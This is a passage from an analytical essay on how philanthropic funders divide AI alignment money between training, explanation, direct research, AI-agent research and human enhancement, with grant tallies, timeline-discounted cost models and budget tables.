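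The table omits government money. The UK AI Security Institute puts the Alignment Project's budget at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* also reports £59 million for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Both programmes mainly fund direct research.

### Why the totals disagree

Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. Manifund's broader figure of $409 million combines two public lists of grants, with $324.3 million for work on advanced AI and $85.0 million for projects on catastrophic risks in general, some of which have little to do with AI.

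The lists are also incomplete. Coefficient Giving's own $351 million is more than the first list's total, and the public database still included neither Resolution's grant nor the one for Tsimerman's institute by November 2026. The second list's total for 2025 also fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in autumn 2026, apparently because somebody changed the dates or categories of some grants.

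The total for 2024 depends even more on what is counted. Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, counted about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight projects that year. Coefficient Giving's letter reports $46 million for technical AI safety, and its September post reports $168 million, including security and field-building. All three figures could be right, so people can quote the lowest to argue that funders neglect alignment or the highest to argue that they don't.

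If the technical figures are part of the wider totals, technical work rose from 27% of this spending in 2024 to 45% in 2025, when it reached $157 million. Coefficient Giving doesn't say how it divided the rest between security and field-building.

SFF's figures are also inconsistent. Its two announcements for 2023 add up to $42 million, but Manifund gives a total of $33 million, based on a chart on SFF's website. The difference is close to the $9.6 million in grants that another programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised and SFF included in its announcements.

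Money committed in one year may also be spent over several. Kairos's $50 million has to last two years and Epoch AI's $68 million has to last three, so record commitments in one year may not mean a record amount of research that year.

### One funder's grants in detail

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists grants worth $34.33 million, so anyone can apply the rule to them. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies 86% of the money as AI funding and 7% as biosecurity funding.

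The grants that most clearly funded transmission went to Lightcone Infrastructure ($1.31 million), the fellowship organiser PIBBSS ($1.01 million), MATS ($289,000) and AI Safety Camp ($200,000). Together they received $2.8 million, or 8% of the total. Including a few smaller training programmes and regional hubs raises the share to about a tenth.

Only two grants clearly count as funding for intelligence. Ovelle Bio, which is trying to grow human eggs from stem cells, received $667,000, and FABRIC, which runs camps for gifted teenagers, received $85,000. Together they received $752,000, or 2% of the total. Ovelle received more than twice as much as MATS, but MATS gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving and had less need of SFF's, so SFF doesn't necessarily think Ovelle is worth twice as much.

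SFF also recommended about $1.4 million for small groups and individuals working on alignment theory, including $258,000 for Wentworth's research. These grants are for direct research, even when the researcher holds a strong version of the intelligence view. Most of the remaining money went to policy, biosecurity, evaluation of AI models and public communication.

### Money for enhancement

SFF planned a separate round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment" in 2026, with a budget of $2 million to $4 million. Its announcement (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026) invites technical research on enhancement and philosophical research on how people should use it. Climate change and animal welfare each got a round with the same budget.

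This is between 0.1% and 0.2% of Manifund's total for 2026. It would pay for 19 to 38 MATS fellows at $105,000 each. Benson-Tilsen is one of the people who recommend grants in this round.

Applications closed on 8 July. SFF expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November but hadn't published any by the start of that month. The final amount could be well above the plan. In SFF's main round, a track for projects that protect human freedom had the same planned budget but received $31 million, nearly eight times the top of the planned range. If the enhancement round exceeded its plan by as much, it would still receive less than 2% of all the money in the table.

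Smaller donors show even less interest. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants from its 2025 budget, totaling about $2 million, made by people who can distribute Manifund's money as they like. The closest to enhancement was a pilot experiment on reducing people's need for sleep, which got $1,150 from four people. Benson-Tilsen wouldn't count even that, because staying awake longer doesn't make anyone better at solving hard problems.

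### When mixed grants change column

Any overall comparison can change depending on how large mixed grants are classified. The table sorts the six grants from Coefficient Giving, which total about $384 million, in different ways.

| Treatment | Transmission | Intelligence | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As sorted above | $76M | $10M | $160M | $138M |
| Resolution counts as transmission | $236M | $10M | $0 | $138M |
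| Resolution counts as intelligence | $76M | $170M | $0 | $138M |
| Resolution and Kairos both count as intelligence | $26M | $220M | $0 | $138M |
| Resolution counts as direct research | $76M | $10M | $0 | $298M |

Transmission gets either 24 times as much as intelligence or less than half as much, depending on how a reader counts one organisation. The six grants are also a poor sample, because Coefficient Giving or the grantee chose to publicise them.

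The same thing happens on a smaller scale at SFF. PIBBSS both recruits researchers from other sciences and mentors them. Moving its grant to the intelligence column leaves transmission with $1.80 million and intelligence with $1.77 million.

In every version, biological enhancement gets hardly any money, and direct research, policy and security get a great deal. If funders are betting on more intelligence, they are mainly betting on machine intelligence. Resolution's grant is largely a bet on automated research, so it would be wrong to say that funders have rejected the intelligence view.

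Manifund's *Announcing Trace* introduced a database of over 4,500 grants that could support a larger count. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that they may be wrong, so someone would have to check the biggest grants by hand. This is manageable because a few dozen grants probably account for most of the money.

### What companies spend

AI companies publish little about their own spending on alignment, and the sums they do announce are mostly gifts to outsiders. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a joint fund of more than $10 million, to which philanthropists also contributed. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time it values at $250 million over five years, and the data company Mercor has set aside $5 million for safety research.

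Internal spending is almost certainly much larger. If the leading companies together employed 500 people on safety, and each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, the total would be $500 million a year, nearly as much as all the funders in the table gave in 2025. Most of it would count as direct research. But if a fifth paid for AI agents that do alignment research, that would add $100 million a year to the intelligence column, ten times what Tsimerman's institute received.

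These numbers are invented, so a donor can't use them to estimate what companies spend. They illustrate why a donor who wants to correct an imbalance should first find out what companies already pay for. Companies have an obvious interest in automated research, but less reason to fund a tutorial on a rival's work or an independent check of their own work.

### Shorter forecasts

Berger writes that in early 2025, Coefficient Giving came to believe that technical AI safety no longer lacked useful research paradigms, and that the main bottlenecks were now funding and talent. The organisation responded with an open call for proposals, and its technical giving more than tripled. Berger's account is its clearest public statement on the subject, but it does not clearly support either view, because "talent" could mean a few exceptional people or a few hundred competent ones.

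By September 2026, forecasts about AI had become the main argument for giving faster. Coefficient Giving says many experts now expect AI to transform the world sooner than they previously thought, perhaps within a few years. In March, Berger had warned that its AI giving might not rise much that year, but in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

A forecast of short AI timelines rules out slow interventions, but it doesn't settle the choice between training people and paying for AI. Kairos used to worry that students would take too long to be useful, and estimated one to three years before its best participants had an impact. It now estimates five to nine months, partly because more people are dropping out of university or leaving good jobs to work on AI safety. The new estimate covers only the most promising participants, and someone who has changed jobs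 hasn't necessarily produced anything yet.

Others think training is less valuable if AI timelines are short. In a discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one commenter guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI at research. Another replied that very little of anyone's impact in the field comes from research, but that does little to justify programmes that train researchers.

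The post, by a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, relies partly on a "multiplier effect". Suppose someone spends a year bringing two researchers into the field. If each works for five years, that year has produced ten years of research. If only the next two years matter, and the recruits start after the first, it has produced two. The multiplier is still above one, but a bad mentor or a weak recruit could easily cancel the gain.

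Coefficient Giving's second reason for speed is that it expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use the new money well. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now may be more useful than the same amount in two years. This favours grantees that can grow quickly, such as training programmes and large research institutes, over a writer who explains one theorist's work and couldn't usefully spend $20 million.

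### Too few grantmakers

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. It said that making one fewer hire would usually leave millions of dollars unspent for another year. It was trying to hire at least ten grantmakers and generalists, and extended the deadline because too few people had applied.

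Manifund counts 43 people on AI teams among the 119 who work on Coefficient Giving's grants. If those teams commit $1 billion in 2026, each person will handle about $23 million on average. In September, Coefficient Giving still called staff time the main limit on doing more.

Coefficient Giving finds grantees by answering proposals, renewing and expanding earlier grants, and looking for founders to start organisations it thinks should exist. Looking for founders takes far more staff time per dollar, and Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls to make room for it. This helps with gaps nobody has applied to fill, but people with their own ideas have one fewer place to send them.

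The shortage of grantmakers also favours large grants. Resolution's $160 million took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, and the initial $10 million for Tsimerman's institute took 12 days. The new platform grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, an average of about $30,000 each. Giving away $160 million in grants of that size would take about 5,300 grants, which would keep one person busy for more than ten years even if each took only four hours. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that the lack of grantmakers hurts small projects most, and this arithmetic supports that claim.

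Some funders find small grants too slow to make, so they hand them to another organisation. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving passed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, a training organisation that had made 1,276 grants by November, averaging about $7,200 each. Most of these people want to enter the field, so a funder that delegates small grants can end up supporting a training organisation's view of who belongs in it.

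The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that a shortage of grantmakers could explain why good organisations still lacked money. He named five organisations, including MATS, that could each use another $10 million. He also pointed out that SFF temporarily hires people who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. In 2026, twelve of these temporary hires recommended $63 million, or about $5 million each.

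Coefficient Giving replied that some of these organisations want money from other donors, some could spend more but not well enough to meet its standard, and others are waiting for someone to review them. It added that most of its new staff would work on strategy and on creating organisations, which takes longer than judging applications.

Part-time evaluators can move a lot of money to groups that already exist. But SFF's 2026 round caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, as the chief executive of the company that runs it admitted. Lightcone Commons is trying a similar system, with evaluators who earn 2% of what they recommend. It planned to distribute about $20 million in its first round and now expects to distribute about $45 million. If those grants turn out well, the shortage will look more like the result of a choice about how to organise the work.

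Hiring standards also contribute to the shortage. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker once told Alexander that the job needed relatively senior people, perhaps with six years' experience. A colleague disagreed, saying that several people had joined soon after university and directed large sums within 18 months. Another commenter claimed that all of them had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Potential applicants who hear this may reasonably conclude that it isn't worth applying.

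### Results that are easy to show

Berger presents MATS as an early bet that succeeded, citing its growth and the share of its alumni who work in AI safety, which is evidence a donor can understand quickly.

Kairos offers similar evidence. It used an AI agent to find around 80 people who took full-time jobs at central AI safety organisations after its programmes, and staff checked each case. If a researcher who stays in the field is worth the $140,000 that MATS seems to spend on one, Kairos should produce about 360 in two years for its $50 million. It can probably count them within months of each programme, but working out who would have joined the field anyway will be much harder.

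The benefits of better explanations are harder to count than those of training. If a write-up saves 50 researchers two weeks each, the benefit doesn't show up in the number of career changes or alumni. Enhancement is harder still, since it may produce no researchers to count for decades. Funders don't say they prefer training because it is easy to count, but an organisation that has to justify its renewal every two years will naturally favour work with measurable results in that time.

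Surveys point in the same direction. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in work on the long-term future, what had drawn them to this work and helped them have more impact. Its stated aim was to make better grants, and it mostly invited people its own staff or advisers had suggested. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* cites later surveys and many conversations as evidence that past programmes had large and predictable effects on the people now in the field.

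This is useful evidence about the programmes that existed. If many good researchers independently name the same workshop, it probably helped. But a survey of people who joined misses the physicist who visited a university group and found it dull, and nobody can credit a programme that no funder paid for. Suppose funders supported 200 student groups and approached only five scientists directly, and 100 respondents came through the groups and five through the direct approaches. The survey would make student groups look 20 times as important, even though the average group produced half a researcher and each direct approach produced one.

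### Why enhancement gets so little

Coefficient Giving's account of its plans doesn't mention human enhancement, so outsiders have to guess why it was left out. The long delay before enhancement could help would be reason enough for a funder who expects AGI soon.

In *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), Benson-Tilsen says he would like something faster than choosing genes but sees no faster method that seems likely to work. He still supports research on choosing genes because he hopes for a pause in AI development and doubts confident forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon. Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive probably explains more of the difference in funders' spending than disagreement about how useful very intelligent people would be.

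SFF gives a broader reason for its round. It hopes enhancement will let people keep pace with AI economically, so that AI doesn't replace them. A donor could accept that reason and still doubt that enhanced people would solve alignment in time. Another donor could want their help with alignment without caring about economic competition.

Controversy probably also affects what gets funded. Benson-Tilsen warns that a project which ignores ethics and public opinion would lose talent, money and political support. Berger expects that working with more donors will tempt Coefficient Giving to be more cautious, though he wants it to keep making bets that seem weird. In 2026, SFF's organisers set up a panel of nine outside organisations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. The panel had no veto, but the decision to consult it shows that the organisers worry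 about more than research value. No funder in the table has publicly said that it rejected an enhancement project because it was controversial.

One person in the discussion of Coefficient Giving's hiring post offered to make grants for intelligence amplification. They had already asked a couple of people at the organisation whether it was worth applying, and nobody had replied. The silence is very weak evidence of hostility, since an organisation that can't review its own grantees on time may also fail to answer messages.

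### Beliefs and applicants

Grant patterns can reflect what a funder believes or who applied for money. Coefficient Giving is one of the better examples of belief shaping grants, because it decided that funding and talent were the main shortages, issued a funding call, and then tripled its technical grants. Kairos also changed its programmes after deciding, in early 2026, that the field lacked generalists (people who manage, organise and start projects) more than researchers. That is a belief about institutional capacity, and it explains why some of the $50 million will go to new organisations instead of new scientists.

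But Berger also says that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well and divides its funding among different approaches, so inferring one from its grant totals is risky. In its hiring post, Coefficient Giving mentions important gaps for which it hasn't received good applications, including better ways to monitor AI systems' written reasoning. Someone who looked only at the grants might think it considered that work unimportant.

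SFF's totals are even weaker evidence of what its donors believe. Its evaluators state how much they value each application, the donors decide how much to trust each evaluator, and software turns their answers into suggested amounts. In 2026, this process gave the freedom track more than twice as much as the main track, the reverse of what SFF had planned. Some decisions are unrelated to bottlenecks. In October, for example, SFF withdrew a new recommendation for Wentworth because it objected to his public statements.

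An open call for applications can change who applies. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and announced 60 grants. Many of the applicants might never have approached a small American fund. A funder that has never invited mathematicians, explainers or biologists to apply can't conclude from their absence that they aren't interested.

The totals also reflect how much each kind of work costs, not just how much funders value it. Ten full-time explainers at $100,000 each would cost $1 million a year, less than 1% of Resolution's grant. A funder could hire every good explainer it could find and still appear to neglect explanatory writing in a table of dollars.

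Funders could clear up much of this by publishing how many applications of each kind they receive and accept. Suppose a funder accepts 40 of 400 training projects and two of ten enhancement projects of similar size. Training gets 20 times as much money, even though the funder accepted enhancement projects at twice the rate. That funder has too few enhancement applicants and should look for more. If it had instead accepted two of 400 enhancement projects, the same totals would reflect its own judgement.

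SFF's enhancement round is a good place to start, because it had a public deadline, a separate form and evaluators chosen for their expertise. If the round attracted dozens of strong projects and ran out of money, other donors could fund the rest. If SFF struggled to find $2 million worth of strong projects, finding scientists who want to do the work would help more than a bigger budget next year.

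## Dividing a budget between the interventions

Suppose a funder has $10 million to spend on alignment. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving said it expected to grant about 100 times as much for AI in 2026, so this funder can do little to change the balance of the whole field. But $10 million could speed up one line of research, and the funder can decide what to buy by finding out what is slowing it. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

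### Estimating the two times

The funder can measure the absorption time, *C*, by timing how long outsiders take to build on a new result, as suggested earlier. To find the whole group's search time, *S*/*n*, the funder can look up how long each question was open before somebody answered it.

Averaging only the answered questions would underestimate how long search takes. Suppose ten questions took an average of three months to answer, and five more have been open for six months each. If search times are exponentially distributed, the best estimate of the average is the total months of searching divided by the number of answers. That is (30 + 30)/10 = 6 months, twice the average for the answered questions.

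Suppose the line needs five more results. It has four capable searchers who would each take 24 months to find one, and each result takes 6 months to absorb. The formula from earlier gives 5 × (24/4 + 6) = 60 months.

### What a saved month costs

Two more searchers would cut the total to 50 months. Better explanations and teaching would do the same if they cut absorption time from 6 months to 4, so the funder should buy whichever is cheaper.

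Searchers are expensive to find. Tsimerman's institute might spend $830,000 to $3.3 million for each professor who keeps working on alignment. If each then costs $200,000 a year for 50 months, two would cost $3.3 million to $8.3 million in total, or $330,000 to $830,000 per month saved. An explainer and a part-time mentor might together cost $300,000 a year, which is $1.25 million over 50 months, or $125,000 per month saved.

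But nobody has shown that an explainer and a mentor can cut absorption by a third in alignment. If they cut it by only a tenth, the total falls to 57 months and each month saved costs about $475,000. They have to cut absorption by about a seventh to be better value than even the cheapest recruits.

### When AI does the searching

Now suppose AI agents cut a researcher's search time from 24 months to 6. The total falls to 37.5 months. Adding two more searchers would then lower it only to 35, while the same cut in absorption would lower it to 27.5.

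This leaves out checking. If *V* is the time it takes to check each result, the formula becomes

*T* = *k*(*S*/*n* + *C* + *V*).

AI saves 4.5 months of searching per result, so the gain disappears if checking its work adds as much time. With *V* at about 7 months, as in the earlier example where one in ten of the agents' results was right, the total is 72.5 months, a year longer than without AI. If each check takes three weeks, at least 15% of the agents' results have to be right for AI to save any time.

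| Case | Total in months | Two more searchers | Absorption cut by a third | Checking time halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder problems, *S* = 60 | 105 | 80 | 95 | – |
| Original example, *S* = 24 | 60 | 50 | 50 | – |
| AI cuts *S* to 6 | 37.5 | 35 | 27.5 | – |
| AI cuts *S* to 6, but *V* = 7 | 72.5 | 70 | 62.5 | 55 |

The most important assumption is how much AI shortens the search for the particular results this line needs. Recruits and explanations save the same amount of time if AI doesn't shorten the search at all, but explanations save four times as much if AI cuts *S* to 6. A funder who supports conceptual research should probably use one of the first two rows, because there is no good evidence yet that AI finds such results faster.

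In the last row, a second checker at $300,000 a year would halve the checking time. Each month saved would cost about $79,000, roughly half what it would cost with the explainer and mentor in the same case. But good checkers may be hard to find. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They reported that senior engineers notice when AI has written badly designed code, while junior ones often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later. If the same is true of research, the best checkers are senior researchers, whom the field also needs as mentors.

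### Discounting for delay

An intervention is worth little if it starts to help only after AI has taken over the research. Forecasters disagree about how soon that could happen. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, AI Futures Project, 2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

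The table converts each forecast into a rough discount. Under the short forecast, AI has a 50% chance of taking over each year, compared with just under 5% under the long one, which puts the long forecast's median in 2040.

| Intervention | Starts to help after | Chance it is in time, short forecast | Chance it is in time, long forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining an existing result | 3 months | 84% | 99% |
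| Recruiting someone already qualified | 6 months | 71% | 98% |
| Training a beginner | 2 years | 25% | 91% |
| Recruiting someone who must first study | 4 years | 6% | 82% |
| Selecting an embryo now | 27 years | Practically zero | 26% |

A constant yearly chance is a simplification. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, roughly twice what the long forecast implies.

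The same discount applies to the whole line of research. Cutting the total time from 37.5 months to 27.5 raises the chance of finishing in time from 11% to 20% on the short forecast, and from 86% to 89% on the long one. On the short forecast, though, the funder would do better to choose a problem that needs only two results. With the same search and absorption times, it would take 15 months and have a 42% chance of finishing in time.

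Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving argued in June 2026 that people shouldn't treat a median forecast as a deadline, because important decisions about AI will be spread over many years. Levin's example is someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a degree that makes them 40% more effective until 2036. Levin uses rough weights from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who assigns 15% of the importance to the years before 2029 and 45% to the period between 2029 and 2036. Starting now scores 15 + 45 = 60, and studying first scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. A funder faces a similar choice between a recruit who starts now and one who studies for two years first.

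But if work before 2029 makes three times as much difference, because fewer people are working on the problem, starting now scores 90. Levin admits the threefold figure could be completely wrong, but any multiplier above 1.2 favours starting now. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives a reason for caution. If AI research isn't fully automated until 2045, the safety community will have had 20 more years to understand the problem and accumulate resources, although it may lack good ways to spend the money.

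Research can also lose value with delay for reasons unrelated to AI's arrival. In an older model that the Center for AI Safety commissioned, research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed, partly because early researchers can influence a small field more. At that rate, one year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now. Someone who thinks alignment research will become easier as better models arrive could reasonably reverse the discount and pay more for students than for professionals.

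An enforced pause would make slow interventions more valuable. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Christiano's case for pausing progress on frontier AI algorithms until security and alignment are ready. Researchers could presumably keep using existing models during the pause, so search would stay fast while beginners had time to learn. If governments restricted existing models too, the line would again take the original 60 months and need human searchers more. A five-year pause would be long enough for most apprenticeships, but far too short for children born after embryo selection to help.

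### Recruits need teachers, and teachers need results

In the formula, adding two searchers and improving explanations saves 20 months, the sum of what each saves alone, but in practice either may be of little use without the other.

Suppose the funder spends $3 million on 20 recruits at $150,000 each, pays nobody to teach them, and two of them become capable researchers. With the same money, the funder could pay for 16 recruits and half the time of four senior researchers, each of whom would mentor four recruits. If 30% of those recruits succeed, the funder gets about five capable researchers instead of two.

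Teichman's interviewees said that organisations without enough mentors reject promising people who would need help. Spending more on recruitment alone would mostly increase the number of people waiting for mentors.

Teachers also need results to explain. If a line of research produces one result a year and an explanation takes three months, one person can keep up with four such lines, and a second would soon run out of useful work. Kidd suggests grouping a theorist, an experimenter and a distiller, which would give the distiller a result to explain and a colleague who needs the explanation. Some researchers could also do part of the teaching themselves. A person quoted in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* says that capacity building complements research and that researchers should spend more time on it.

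### Testing before committing

If there is a 60% chance that the explainer and mentor won't help, a $1.25 million commitment to them has an expected loss of $750,000. A $100,000 trial that reliably showed whether they would help would be well worth paying for.

Some of Teichman's interviewees suggested four-week work trials for recruits. These would produce less research than a three-month fellowship but let organisations assess four or five times as many people. Thirty trials at $10,000 each would cost $300,000.

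Application forms are a poor substitute. MATS (2026) found in three cohorts that its coding test predicted who got in but barely predicted how mentors later rated the fellows. The test may still screen out weak applicants. Experienced researchers also misjudge people. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) describes a senior researcher who reassessed 60 junior ones. The two who had turned out best had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

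For apprenticeships, the funder could pay for the study suggested earlier for MATS, which would compare participants with applicants who were narrowly rejected. Thomas-Walters notes that programmes already have the application scores and that many applicants' jobs and publications are public, so the study wouldn't disrupt a current cohort. Most programmes are too small to learn much alone, but the funder could pay several of them to pool their data, with the applicants' consent.

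The funder needs to know what share of the AI agents' results is correct. Researchers could give the agents 50 questions from the line of research that have already been answered but not yet published, so that marking is quick. Some of these should be questions that researchers found hard to state exactly, or the test will overstate the agents' ability.

### Committing the money

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tentatively concludes that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. For this funder, that would be $500,000 to $3.5 million a year. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's latest forecast has good reason to spend even faster, because money left in 2029 may be useless.

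Here is one reasonable way to divide the money for a funder who expects AI to be good at searching but often wrong.

| Use | Short forecast | Median of 2040 | Long enforced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking agents' results and designing measures | $4M | $2M | $1.5M |
| AI agents and computing | $1.5M | $1M | $1M |
| Explanations and tools | $1M | $1.5M | $1.5M |
| Recruits who can start now | $2M | $1.5M | $1.5M |
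| Apprenticeships, including mentors' pay | $0.5M | $2M | $2.5M |
| Research on human enhancement | $0 | $0.5M | $1M |
| Tests and reserve | $1M | $1.5M | $1M |

Under the short forecast, most of the money goes to work that helps within months. The $4 million for checking would pay for about six senior people for two years. Under the long forecast, more money goes to apprenticeships because most beginners would finish training in time, and some could later become checkers and mentors. Enhancement gets a substantial sum only during a pause that could last decades, and a funder who objects to enhancement could put that money into apprenticeships.

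A funder who can't choose between the forecasts should start with explanations and checking. Both can begin quickly and would still be useful if AI developed more slowly than expected. The funder can promise someone two years' pay to produce explanations, and make a third year depend on whether anyone has used them.

### When to move money

Forecasts can change faster than grants. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that can replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. In November, the group concluded from METR's estimates that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large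 by then.

The November forecast could move back too, because the biggest reason for the change was METR's report, and METR's estimate of the speedup is very uncertain.

The funder should therefore review the division every three months. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates that a funder who was nearly certain of medium timelines would do 40% better by switching to a short-timelines plan after learning that AI was coming sooner. Switching in the opposite direction would bring a 20% improvement. These figures rest on Cook's own guesses, but they suggest that it is worse to be late in noticing that AI is coming sooner than in noticing that it is coming later.

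Evidence from the research itself is at least as useful. If researchers start absorbing results quickly but new results are still rare, the explainer has done the job and the funder should pay for more searching. If unchecked results pile up for two reviews in a row, the funder should stop buying computing and hire another checker. If the agents start to turn vague questions into exact ones that experienced researchers want to use, human searchers become less valuable even for conceptual work, and the funder should recruit fewer of them.

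The next grant should pay for mentors' time if recruits are waiting for supervision, and for recruits if mentors have free places. Funders would have reason to move money into slow interventions if a pause became law, with inspections and penalties, but not if governments had only announced that they were discussing one.

### Counting the wrong things

The easiest mistake is to count participants instead of the work they do later. Thomas-Walters examined 17 AI safety talent programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Job placements are a better measure than attendance, but they still overstate the effect. Suppose 75 of a programme's 100 alumni get jobs in the field. If 30 of them wouldn't have done so without the programme, and half of those 30 took jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone just as good, the programme has added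 15 researchers.

Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety faster, and that choosing fellows at random could lead to weaker cohorts at a time when every cohort matters. That is a fair description of a useful programme, but it means a funder should count how much sooner fellows start. If a fellow would have entered the field a year later anyway, the programme has added one year of research, not a whole career.

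Cost-effectiveness models can hide the same mistake. In the Center for AI Safety's models, a $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, yields 150 quality-adjusted years of research, while a $9 million programme called Atlas yields 43. Taken literally, these figures imply that the funder should spend the whole $10 million on about 1,900 such events. The Center for AI Safety warns against taking the numbers out of context. Before paying for a second event, a funder should ask who changed what they work on after the first and read what those people have written since.
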